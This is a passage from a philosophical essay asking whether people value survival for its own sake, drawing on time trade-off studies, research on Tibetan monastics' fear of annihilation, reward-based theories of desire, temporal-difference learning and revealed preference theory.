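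The formula is too simple to describe most people. Because it gives every year of delay the same weight, an agent with a k of 0.01 would give up ten good years, which score 10.1, for a coma of 1,100 years followed by one good day, which scores about 11.0. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Someone might care a lot about the first few decades of delay and very little about the rest, and she would still value delay for its own sake.

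A more serious problem is that hope of a longer life can produce the same choice. Suppose Limbo Man's k is 0, but he thinks there is a 10% chance that a century of medical research will let doctors give him ten extra good years. The coma's expected G is then 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11, so he would give up as much as one good year for it, exactly as he would with a k of 0.01 and no such hope. The last row of this table combines a smaller positive k with a smaller chance of extra years.

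| What he cares about and expects | k | Chance of ten extra good years | Ordinary life | Coma | Value of the coma over the ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with no hope of more good life | 0.01 | 0% | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1 |
| Good life only, with some hope of more | 0 | 10% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Both | 0.005 | 5% | 10.05 | 11.05 | 1 |

Kamm stipulates that the coma brings no extra good, but people choose according to what they believe, and few would be certain that a hundred years could do nothing for them. Stopping everything on Earth for the century would remove any hope, since the doctors would stop too, but it would also make the case so strange that people might not know what they would choose. Lengthening the coma doesn't solve the problem either. With a k of 0.01 and no hope, Limbo Man would give up twice as much for 200 years as for 100, but so would a hopeful Limbo Man who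 thought the second century doubled his chances. The same difficulty arises in cases without comas, because many combinations of values and beliefs can lead to the same behaviour.

### People who refuse to trade any time

Health economists routinely ask people how much life they would give up for better health, a method called the time trade-off. *Unconscious death thoughts* (Stalmeier et al., 2026) gives the example of someone choosing between ten years in a wheelchair and a shorter life in full health. If she is indifferent between the ten years and seven healthy ones, researchers give life in a wheelchair a value of 0.7. Some health authorities use such values when deciding which treatments to pay for.

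Many people won't give up any time alive to be rid of a health problem. Miller and Mody, in *A Descriptive Analysis to Investigate the Differences Between Traders and Non-Traders*, put the usual share of these "non-traders" at between 15% and 60%. The standard method gives their answer a value of 1, as if they thought the health problem made life no worse. They may instead value life itself so highly that they won't exchange it for comfort.

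The formula gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a year in a wheelchair contains 0.7 of what a healthy year contains, as it does for the woman in the example. Ten such years score 7 + 10k, and nine healthy years score 9 + 9k. She would refuse to give up even one year only if k were more than 2, which means that just being alive for a year was worth more to her than everything in two healthy years. Some people may feel that way, or may think it wrong to shorten a life for any reason, but that is a lot to assume about so many respondents. Someone who thought a year in a wheelchair was 0.95 as good as a healthy one would refuse even with a k of 0.

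With a smaller k of 0.2, ten years in the wheelchair would score 9 and each healthy year 1.2, so she would be indifferent between those ten years and 7.5 healthy ones. Researchers would record a value of 0.75, and they couldn't tell her apart from a woman who had no terminal wish to live but thought life in a wheelchair was slightly better than the first woman does.

In *Back to the future*, van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2016) looked for other reasons why people give up more or less time. In an online survey, 1,067 Dutch people aged 18 to 65 each answered three trade-off questions about a ten-year period. The researchers then asked whether they had been thinking of something they wanted to stay alive for, or an age they wanted to reach. About 16% had, and in 62% of those cases they were thinking of children or grandchildren, such as a birth, a wedding or seeing them become independent.

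After adjustment for age, health and several other factors, respondents who had such an event in mind gave up about 0.6 years less than others. Having children was associated with giving up about 0.3 years less. These people resemble the father whose desire for his daughter's happiness gives him a reason to live. A woman who wants to be at her granddaughter's wedding in nine years has a good reason to refuse a trade that would leave her eight healthy years, even if she values survival only because it lets her attend it.

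Fear of death was also associated with giving up less time. Van Nooten and colleagues asked people to rate their fear from 0 to 100, and their results imply that people at the top of the scale would give up about 0.9 years less than people at the bottom. A high rating doesn't necessarily show a terminal wish to live. The question was "Are you afraid of death?", and a respondent could give a high rating because she was afraid of pain or worried about what would happen to her children. People who supported euthanasia gave up slightly more time, so moral views about ending life may also affect the answers. Together, all the factors in the final analysis accounted for only 8% of the variation in the number of years people gave up.

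Stalmeier and colleagues tested a less obvious explanation, that the questions might stir up unconscious thoughts of death, which could then affect how much time people are willing to lose. They randomly assigned 4,572 members of the Dutch public to complete a simple time trade-off, rate health on a scale, write about their own deaths, or, for comparison, write about watching television. Everyone also completed words with a missing letter, such as "doo_", which in Dutch can become *dood* (death) or *doof* (deaf).

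People who had done the time trade-off produced an average of 2.86 death-related words out of a possible 11, compared with 2.98 for those who had written about television and 3.24 for those who had written about their own deaths. The number of death-related words had no association with how much time people were willing to trade. Unconscious dread therefore doesn't seem to explain the answers, at least in an online survey. However, the researchers had ended the survey early for anyone who reported severe anxiety or depression, and thoughts of death may affect those people most.

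Some answers may not reflect a settled preference. In the same study, about 13% of the people who did the wheelchair task gave inconsistent answers, switching more than once between the wheelchair and the shorter life as the number of healthy years fell.

The time trade-off has a more basic limitation as a test for terminal value, because each extra year it offers is a year of conscious life, with whatever good things the respondent expects in it. Only a question more like Kamm's, in which the good life stays the same and the date of death changes, would separate k from G.

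### Tibetan monastics and the fear of annihilation

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues came closer to asking about annihilation itself. Buddhists traditionally hold that no self lasts through a person's life, and that anyone who fully accepts this has no reason to fear the self's destruction. The researchers therefore expected Tibetan monks and nuns to be less afraid of annihilation than other people, and more willing to give up some of their own lives for a stranger.

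The monastics said they accepted the doctrine. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement that a person has an unchanging core self at 1.71 on average, compared with 5.45 among Americans. When asked how much they would resemble their present selves in five years, all the monastics answered zero out of 100. About 95% said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death.

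Nichols and colleagues measured fear by asking 1,585 people what would frighten them about dying a year from now. The questionnaire has separate items for unfulfilled plans, the effect on family, punishment after death and several other worries, and four items on annihilation, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on these four. The averages for lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, American Christians and nonreligious Americans all fell between 3.04 and 3.63. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and their answers averaged 2.23.

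The monastics stood out for their fear of annihilation. Their general fear of death, measured by their total scores on the questionnaire, was similar to that of most other groups, and they believed in an afterlife at least as much as the others did.

The researchers also asked 1,181 people to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. One dose of a medicine would give them six more months. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Across ten questions, the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72.1% kept the medicine every time, compared with 34.3% of Indian Hindus, 31.2% of nonreligious Americans and 25.7% of American Christians. The researchers did not give this task to lay Buddhists.

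The monastics' answers don't show that most of them had a strong terminal wish to live, because the six months they kept would have contained things they wanted, and because keeping the medicine also depends on how much a person cares about the stranger. Suppose someone counts a year of a stranger's life as worth w of a good year of her own. If the stranger would gain five years, she keeps the medicine when 0.5 + 0.5k is more than 5w. With a w of 0.05, she keeps it even if k is 0, because 0.5 is more than 0.25. With a w of 0.15, she gives it away if k is 0 and keeps it if k is 1. The monastics' answers could therefore reflect a high k, a low w, or both.

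Nichols and colleagues mention other possible explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than the other participants about what they would do, though the researchers see no reason to think so. The monastics may also have believed that they would do more good than a randomly chosen stranger, in which case they would have wanted the six months for other people's sake.

The fear scores are harder to explain in these ways, since the four items are about the destruction of the self rather than what the person would miss. But someone might be terrified of losing her self only because she thinks everything else she cares about depends on it.

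The monastics' continued fear of annihilation is more suggestive of a terminal value. If they feared it only because they believed in a lasting self, giving up the belief should have removed the fear, just as learning that penicillin was harmful would remove the wish to give it. A terminal wish to go on existing might remain without that belief.

However, Nichols and colleagues doubt that the monastics had given up belief in a self in every sense. They suggest that remembering the past and imagining the future make people feel that they are the same person throughout, even if they deny that a self exists. Training in doctrine might weaken the monastics' confidence that a self continues from one life to the next without weakening the feeling that it continues within this one. Death would then threaten the only self they still felt they had. Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish a belief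 in the self that argument can remove from an innate attachment to it that only prolonged meditation can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

If that explanation is right, the monastics still felt they had something to lose, so we can learn little from their fear about what would happen to the wish if they really lost the belief. Nichols and colleagues propose studying very experienced meditators, which would be a better test. The Buddhists in the existing study all belonged to the Tibetan tradition, and the medicine was imaginary.

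### What self-sacrifice can tell us

Some people give up much more than six months for someone else. When a mother dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, her choice shows how much she valued her survival compared with his, but not whether she wanted to survive as an end or as a means.

Suppose she could expect 40 more good years, and her son's life is worth S to her. Staying on the pavement is worth 40 + 40k to her and jumping is worth S, so she jumps when S is greater than 40 + 40k. If S is 100, she jumps for any k below 1.5. Her sacrifice shows that she doesn't put her own survival above everything else, but she may still have a substantial terminal wish to live.

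A person who sacrifices herself can have a terminal wish to live when a person who refuses does not. A mother with an S of 100 and a k of 1 jumps, because 100 is more than 80, while a mother with an S of 30 and a k of 0 stays where she is, because 30 is less than 40. So whether someone sacrifices herself doesn't reliably show whether she has a terminal wish to live.

A sacrifice would reveal more if the life at stake had very little in it. Imagine a patient who could live another year, awake and free of pain, but with nobody to see, nothing to finish and nothing that she enjoys. Dying now would be as painless as dying at the end of the year. G is close to 0 for her, so if she would make a significant sacrifice to keep the year, the most obvious explanation is that she gives some weight to survival itself. Her year resembles the slightly bad year that Anna, unlike Beth, would rather die than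 live through. The patient's choice would still be ambiguous if she thought a treatment might arrive before the year was over, or believed she had a duty to go on living.

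## Does anything in the brain settle what a person values terminally?

The patient who would sacrifice a lot to keep an empty year might value survival for its own sake, or she might be hoping for a cure. Her choice fits both explanations, but some philosophers think her brain settles which is right, because wanting something for its own sake is a brain state that she either has or lacks. Whether she has a terminal wish to live would then be a fact about her, like her blood type. In the earlier table, Anna gave survival no weight and Beth gave it a k of 10. If these philosophers are right, something in Beth's brain makes her k 10, and it should be possible to say what it is.

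*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) defends the method behind this view, which philosophers call natural kindism. The method is to start from the familiar effects of desire, above all that people act to get what they want, and look for whatever in the brain produces them. If a single kind of thing produces these effects, desire is that thing, much as water turned out to be H₂O. But if two unrelated brain systems produced them, "desire" would be as poor a scientific term as "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals.

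### Wanting something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that desires belong to the brain's reward system, a circuit that runs through the midbrain and basal ganglia and relies on dopamine. Arpaly and Schroeder built a theory of moral motivation on the same idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines it, an organism desires something when its representations of that thing drive reward-based learning. "Reward" here means anything that sets off the kind of learning that makes an organism more likely to repeat what it has just done.

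Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to take that step again, the smile was a reward, and in some sense he wanted it. He probably wanted it as an instance of something more general, such as his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder call his desire for the smile a realizer desire. A person's desire to survive could also be a realizer desire. If she wanted conscious beings in general to go on existing, her own survival would be one instance of what she wanted.

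According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder considers a desire intrinsic if the representation behind it can keep producing reward signals even if the person stops associating it with anything else. Arpaly and Schroeder treat aversions the same way, but with a parallel punishment system. On this account, Beth has a terminal wish not to die if the thought of ceasing to exist could still set off punishment signals after she stopped connecting it with pain, her children or anything else she cares about.

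This condition is easy to confuse with a general tendency to stay alive. In Schroeder's account, even hunger is instrumental, because it comes and goes. He thinks the hungry person wants her blood sugar and similar quantities to stay near their set points, and wants this for its own sake without being aware of it. The reviewer finds this a stretch as a description of a child reaching for a bread roll. But if Schroeder is right about hunger, his theory also implies that a creature could keep itself alive very well without wanting to survive. It would need only desires about sugar, salt and temperature, and no representation of its own existence.

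A tendency to act isn't enough for a desire on this theory either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that he wants the radios on, since turning them on produces no learning signal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on their theory, a creature could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about the weather. Beth could likewise have a terminal wish to live that never made her afraid or led her to avoid danger, and it is hard to see why that would count as a wish to live.

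The reward system may also be the wrong place to look. The reviewer of Schroeder's book notes that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that about 14% of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire* raises a different doubt. Rats without a working dopamine system will starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine, which suggests that desires need the system to produce action, but not that every desire is located there. Some desires might come from judgements about what would be best and depend on the reward system only to produce action. If Beth's wish to live were of that kind, researchers could map her reward system completely and miss it.

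### How a warning becomes bad

Reward signals also change how good or bad a creature takes its situation to be. The standard model of this is temporal-difference learning. The learner stores a value V for each situation, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow. Whenever it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates how far off the estimate was and corrects it:

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

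new V(present situation) = old V(present situation) + α × δ

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, δ is the error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. Many versions also give distant rewards less weight than near ones, but this doesn't affect the example below.

Suppose a rat enters a dark corridor and gets a shock worth −1, after which the experimenter takes it out. The corridor's value starts at 0 because the rat has no expectations, and α is 0.5.

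| Visit | Error (δ) | New value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −1 − (−0.75) = −0.25 | −0.875 |

With more visits the value would approach −1. The corridor has become almost as bad as the shock.

Recordings from monkeys fit this model fairly well. In an experiment that Pober describes, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice, which the monkeys now expected.

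Suppose someone disconnects the shock. If the rat went back into the corridor, r would be 0, the error would be +0.875, and the corridor's value would rise to about −0.44, then to −0.22 on the next visit. But the rat expects −0.875 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else, so it stays away. It gets no new evidence, and the value stays at −0.875 for the rest of its life. An observer would see the rat gain nothing by avoiding a harmless corridor, so avoiding it would look exactly like an end, even though the rat learned to do it as a means of avoiding pain.

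Something similar happens in real animals. In the early 1950s Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a shock, and some went on jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped. Although the dogs couldn't avoid the signal, they could avoid standing still when it came. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) describes Q-learning, a related method in which the learner stores a value for each action in each situation and updates only the values of the actions it takes. A dog that learns this way and always jumps never revises its estimate of standing still. Programmers often make such a learner sometimes choose at random, so that it eventually tries what it has been avoiding.

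One fact about the rat still favours the realist. If the rat had been born with an aversion to corridors, each visit would produce a new punishment, so the corridor's value would not drift back to 0. The brains of the learned-aversion rat and the born-averse rat differ even if the two behave identically, but the difference is in how they would respond to visits that neither makes.

### Means that outlive their ends

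People noticed long before these experiments that a means can turn into an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it will buy, but that some come to want to possess it more than to spend it. He concluded that money had become part of what they counted as happiness. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlast their original causes. One of his examples was a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, later became a rich banker, and still longed for the sea.

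A terminal wish to live could begin in the same way. A child learns to stay alive for the sake of her parents, her games and her dinner, and by the age of 50 she might want to stay alive even if she had nothing like them to live for. Pober accepts that a person can come to desire a cue intrinsically. But the banker's longing might instead be an outdated estimate that would disappear after an unpleasant week on a trawler.

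Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting for the sake of an outcome by making the outcome less appealing. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson around 1980, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then gave some of the rats pellets followed by a drug that made them sick, until those rats refused the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, no pellets came out, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. The rats that had gone off the pellets still pressed less than the others, so they seemed to have been pressing in order to get the food.

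Adams later found that rats with much more practice, about 500 rewarded presses, went on pressing about as much as before even though they no longer wanted the pellets. They may just have had a habit, like the man with the radios, rather than having come to value pressing for its own sake. Failing the devaluation test shows that an action doesn't depend on the animal's present desire for the outcome, but it leaves open whether the animal desires anything else. The result may not carry over easily to people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create such habits in human volunteers through extra practice.

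The equivalent for survival would be to take away everything a woman wants to live for. Suppose that after a bereavement she has lost interest in her work, her friends and her food, but still looks both ways before crossing the road. This could be a habit. If she went to some trouble to find an unfamiliar means of staying alive, such as travelling abroad for a new treatment, that would be stronger evidence that she values survival itself, because habits are old responses to familiar situations. Even then, she might be acting on a value she attached to the thought of death long ago and never had occasion to revise.

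### Nobody learns from being dead

Unlike the rat, which could have gone back into the corridor, a person can't try being dead to find out whether it deserves the value she gives it.

Modellers normally give the end of an episode a value of 0, since no more reward can follow it. Anna expects 50 from the coming year. If she dies at the start of it, the formula gives an error of 0 + 0 − 50 = −50, ignoring later years, which is also her loss according to the deprivation account. For Beth the error would be −60. But neither woman would be alive to correct her estimates, so the difference between −50 and −60 never affects what either of them learns.

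People must therefore get their values for death from something else. They feel pain, lose relatives, watch their parents panic when they run into the road, and imagine what dying would be like. Each of these could make the thought of death bad, as the shock made the corridor bad. If so, no later experience can show them directly that death itself is harmless. A fear that began as a means of avoiding pain could last a lifetime, so we can't conclude that someone terminally values not dying just because her fear never fades.

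A fear that survives argument also may not reflect a terminal value. The agent in the penicillin example recalculates the drug's value whenever its beliefs change, but a stored value stays the same. The rat's would still be −0.875 even if someone could explain to it that the wires had been cut. Likewise, a convinced Epicurean may still feel dread although she no longer believes that anything bad awaits her. This weakens the evidence from the Tibetan monastics, who feared annihilation although they denied that they had lasting selves. Their fear might have been a learned value that didn't change when their beliefs did.

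An important dispute about the reward theory is whether desire is connected with the reward a person receives, as Arpaly and Schroeder hold, or with the reward she expects, as Pober holds. Pober imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of frog legs but loves them when she tries some to please her host. He also imagines Homer, whose mouth waters at a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but who finds it far too sweet when he eats it. It seems natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them. But if desires depend on received reward, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge already wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober's better argument is that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, so it can't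 depend on a reward she receives only afterward.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike expectations, can't be true or false. They also explain addiction by arguing that a drug makes the reward system predict far more reward than the drug delivers, so an addict's cravings are stronger than her desire for the drug for its own sake. Someone's dread of death might similarly be stronger than her aversion to it. But an addict receives the drug, whereas nobody experiences being dead, so there is no received reward to compare the dread with. If only received reward counts, the aversion has to consist in her response to other things, such as a diagnosis or a narrow escape.

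Pober's theory lets the dread itself count, but it doesn't obviously make the wish terminal. On his account, wanting something means responding to cues for a thing that is rewarding even without a cue. Annihilation can't be punishing without a cue, because nobody experiences it as bad. Continued existence might be rewarding, but people nearly always expect it, and the monkeys' dopamine cells stopped responding to juice once the monkeys expected the juice. A sudden reprieve would produce a dopamine signal, but it would do so in Anna as well as in Beth, because Anna gets back a year of good things.

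### Innate signals and acquired goals

An innate response could fill the gap that experience leaves. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) contrasts two accounts of what reward is in human beings. According to the first, nativism, rewards are signals that certain things trigger from birth, such as rich food, sex and injury. On this account, everything else, including a $20 note, science and love, has value only because it predicts those signals.

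For a nativist, Beth would value not dying for its own sake if she had been born with a signal that responds to the prospect of annihilation as such. People do seem to have inborn reactions to suffocation and pain. An inborn reaction to annihilation would be stranger, since it couldn't occur until a child was old enough to understand what annihilation is. If people have no such reaction, nativism implies that nobody has ever had a terminal wish not to die. By the same reasoning, nobody has ever loved a child for the child's own sake, which de Font-Reaulx counts as an objection to nativism. He adds that if the signal were what people ultimately wanted, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that set it off, which most people would regard as a sickness.

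According to the second account, reward consists in achieving the goals a person has acquired, whatever they are, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing her children do well. Beth would then value not dying for its own sake if she had adopted it as a goal and progress towards it had become rewarding in itself. This account fits the way people talk about their aims, and it gives no special status to food and injury.

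De Font-Reaulx objects that the account leaves out how people get their goals. If people learn their goals, something must already count as success in that learning, and on this account only an earlier goal could set that standard. Beth would need an earlier goal that made survival a good goal to adopt. For example, she might have found that she felt calmer once she decided to live as long as possible. Her wish to survive would then have started as a means to calm, and, as with the sailor, we couldn't say when the means became an end. The objection isn't decisive, because a person might be born with a few goals and acquire the rest from them. But a defender of the account would still have to explain what turns a useful goal into a terminal one.

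### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx himself thinks these accounts are wrong to treat reward both as what corrects a person's estimates and as what she ultimately pursues. He compares reward signals with the light that reaches the eye. The light lets us estimate how far away a tree is, but our estimate is about the tree, not the light. Similarly, he thinks reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that people pursue this quantity.

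This view explains why sensible people don't want to press the button, because doing so would give them misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. It also explains how reading can change what we want. A man who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although he hasn't received any new reward signal. Temporal-difference learning still works on this view if the reward signals are right on average. If they are systematically wrong, as when sweetness rewards someone whose basic value is healthy eating, the learner never learns the right values.

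The view relies on what Chandra Sripada (2025) calls valuationism. As de Font-Reaulx summarises it, minds contain simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour and don't require concepts. If that is correct, Beth could value staying alive highly without thinking "survival is good". But a representation of expected value combines everything she expects to follow from survival, so even if we found one in her brain, we wouldn't know how much of it was k.

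In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx goes further and argues that a rational agent doesn't determine an option's value any more than its weight. He doesn't claim that the world contains anything for an agent's estimates of value to be right about. He imagines Kurt, who is motivated only by the pursuit of holiness. We could explain all of Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy.

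De Font-Reaulx concludes that "nothing has terminal or instrumental value full stop". On this view, every motive aims at basic value, so "she values not dying for its own sake" is never strictly true. Anna and Beth both seek basic value but disagree about what will provide it.

This conclusion seems too strong. In his formal model, each step from one situation to the next has some basic value, and the agent estimates the total over all the steps to come. So we can still ask whether Beth attributes basic value to merely living through a year, besides what she attributes to the year's contents and to later years. If she attributes 10 to it, she has something very like a k of 10. But unlike the utilities in the penicillin example, Beth's 10 would be an estimate, which evidence could give her reason to change. Her estimate would also be unusually hard to check, because the proof that temporal-difference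 learning reaches the right values assumes that the learner keeps returning to each situation, and no learner can return after being annihilated.

Dread may not be the kind of state that can be mistaken. Carruthers (2023) contrasts two views of what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. Evaluativists think that the unpleasantness of an experience represents something as bad, without using concepts. Imperativists think that it is more like a command to have less of something. Commands can't be inaccurate the way representations can, so if imperativists are right about dread, Beth's dread of death is not an estimate of anything, and de Font-Reaulx's comparison with perception fails.

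*Pleasure and Desire* adopts a more specific version of the evaluative view, in which pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. Even on this view, dreading death need not mean caring about one's genes, just as liking sweet things doesn't.

### The simplest account of the signals

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell also treat reward as evidence, but as evidence about a person's own values. In their example, a man enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Later he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him whatever his values were, so the disgust is little evidence of them, and he raises his estimate again. A woman could likewise discount her dread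 of death if she decided that it was only an inborn reaction to the thought of suffocating.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers an account of what these estimates are estimates of. It compares values to an object that appears only on a television screen. A computer generated the pictures, so there is no real object behind them, but they are much easier to describe as many views of one thing. Viewers can therefore predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, or notice a scratch they had missed. Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values exist exactly to the extent that her reward signals are easier to describe as the product of one consistent valuation. They admit that this is an empirical claim. If someone's signals don't fit any such valuation, a sceptic is right to deny that she has values.

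On this account, Beth terminally values not dying if the shortest accurate description of her reward signals includes a term for survival. Suppose that describing the signals takes 1,000 bits with a valuation that mentions only the contents of her years. Adding a term for survival takes 20 bits, but describing the signals then takes only another 950. The total falls to 970, so the term belongs in the description. If describing the signals still took 990 bits, the total would be 1,010, and the shortest description would leave the term out.

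The account has an advantage over any test that uses choices alone, because it could distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. Limbo Man might pay the same amount for the coma whether he hoped for extra years or only wanted to delay death. If he hoped for extra years and learned after choosing that the medical research had been abandoned, his expected good life would fall from 11 years to 10, and his reward system would register a loss. If he only wanted the delay, he would lose nothing he had counted on, so his brain could respond differently to the news.

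It also has a weakness, because the length of a description depends on the language. A difference of 30 bits might disappear, or change sign, in a language with a shorter or longer word for survival. With enough varied signals, the choice of language would matter less. But few people ever face a situation that separates survival from everything that depends on it, so the relevant signals may be very scarce.

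Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, disputes another part of Wentworth and Lorell's account. They think that someone who feels a drug rush should conclude that the drug is interfering with her reward signals, as a viewer whose screen turns half blue concludes that the television is faulty. Byrnes replies that some people say they love the drug and value taking it. He thinks they differ from people who disown the craving in how they feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. If a person finds that thought appealing, she calls the drug one of her desires. If she finds it repellent, perhaps for social reasons, she treats the craving as an intrusion from outside, but she hasn't discovered which signals are reliable. He also mentions someone who at first blames her allergy pill for making her drowsy, but later gives up on her work and simply wants to go to bed.

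The same could happen with death. The thought of annihilation might produce equally strong punishment signals in two women. One admires people who fight for every day and says she values her life for its own sake. The other thinks it undignified to cling to life and calls her dread a leftover instinct. If Byrnes is right, they needn't disagree about any evidence. A reply in the same discussion is that the thought of death and the thought of oneself clinging to life produce separate reward signals, and a full valuation would include both. That seems correct, and it implies that the second woman has a terminal aversion to death and an aversion to having that aversion, though she would probably reject this description of herself.

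Another commenter objects that the account confuses values with rewards. A rat finds salt unpleasant until it is short of salt, and then finds it rewarding, but the commenter thinks the rat valued a stable body all along. The reply is that the commenter is right if one valuation covers all of the rat's signals more simply than two would, and otherwise the rat's values have changed. The same question would arise if Beth's wish to live grew weaker whenever she was exhausted. She might have stopped valuing survival for a few hours, or she might always have valued it on condition that she wasn't exhausted.

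### Values in the way people divide their options

All these accounts are attempts to find values in reward signals or in estimates that depend on them. Aronowitz thinks this leaves something out. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish family and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings agree with her opinions. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset. If she had asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten a different lunch.

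Before people can compare options, they have to divide up the possibilities, and there are far too many ways to do it. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a division a state space. Aronowitz allows that a state space could merely reflect an agent's values. An engineer who builds one robot to trim a hedge maze and another to walk through it would give the first a record of the hedges' height and the second a simple floor plan. Because each robot's state space follows from its goal, we could guess the goal from the state space, but we would have no reason to count the state space as a further value.

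Aronowitz argues that people are different because their divisions have sources other than their present rewards. When people watch videos and press a key whenever a new event begins, French speakers press it more often than German speakers when a moving figure changes direction, because French tends to introduce a new verb there. Memory also preserves old divisions, since redrawing them with every change of mind would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what a person values, so Masha is ambivalent. In one sense Masha has stopped caring about meat and dairy, and in another she still cares.

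By this standard, someone could value not dying without any reward signal that favours it. A woman who has read Epicurus might feel calm about death but still sort every holiday, job and medical treatment first by whether it might kill her. On Aronowitz's view, she retains some concern for survival in the way she plans.

It is much less clear that the concern is terminal. Aronowitz measures how good a state space is by the expected utility of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for using it. Death would ruin nearly all of Anna's plans, so she too would benefit from sorting her options by whether they might kill her, although her k is 0. Aronowitz notes that the same state space can be best for many different sets of rewards. Sorting options this way would be evidence of a terminal value only if the woman kept doing it when survival could not serve any of her other goals, and even then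 the habit might be left over from a time when it was useful.

On Aronowitz's account, Masha could either change her way of planning to fit her new opinions or reconsider the opinions, and nothing in the account favours one change over the other. The calm Epicurean is in the same position. Her reward signals conflict with her way of dividing her options over whether death matters, and even a complete description of her brain wouldn't settle the conflict.

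## Can behaviour settle what a person values terminally?

Some economists and philosophers think that to value something is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in a certain pattern. On this view, the calm Epicurean's choices are more than evidence of something hidden in her head. Anyone who knew enough about what she does would know what she values, including whether she values survival.

### Revealed preference

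In 1938 most economists thought that nobody could measure utility, so Paul Samuelson set out to remove it from economics and derive the laws of demand from people's choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the project ended by bringing utility back. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker identified conditions under which a person's choices fit some utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite list of choices. The conditions require only consistency. For example, a patient who chooses a hospice when she could have had surgery must not choose surgery on another day when she could have had the hospice.

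The strong form of revealed preference theory, which Beck attacks, holds that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. On this view, "She prefers the hospice to surgery" just means that she chooses the hospice when both are available.

One objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, and we would be wrong to infer that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful. Likewise, a woman who drinks weedkiller from a lemonade bottle hasn't revealed a preference for death. Thoma replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that economists can describe a person's options as she sees them without saying anything about her motives. On that description, the woman's choice shows that she preferred lemonade, because she thought she was choosing lemonade.

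Thoma adds that the description should include any feature that would change the person's choice if she believed it was present. Beck objects that this reintroduces motives, because a feature changes someone's choice only if she cares about it. Thoma can answer that we find out which features matter by watching whether choices change. That seems fair, but it doesn't help identify terminal values. Anna and Beth would both choose differently if they learned that a drink would kill them, so "this will kill me" belongs in the description of both women's options, although only Beth values survival for its own sake.

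Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, explains why the gap is hard to close. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No consistent ranking of coffee and tea fits both choices, so an economist has to rank more detailed options, such as "coffee on a day with no meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to such detailed options, since someone half asleep just thinks of coffee and makes some. She therefore treats the detailed ranking as a summary of choices, and thinks that more general desires, like a liking for the taste of coffee, explain those choices. We can infer such desires from patterns in the ranking, but they aren't part of it.

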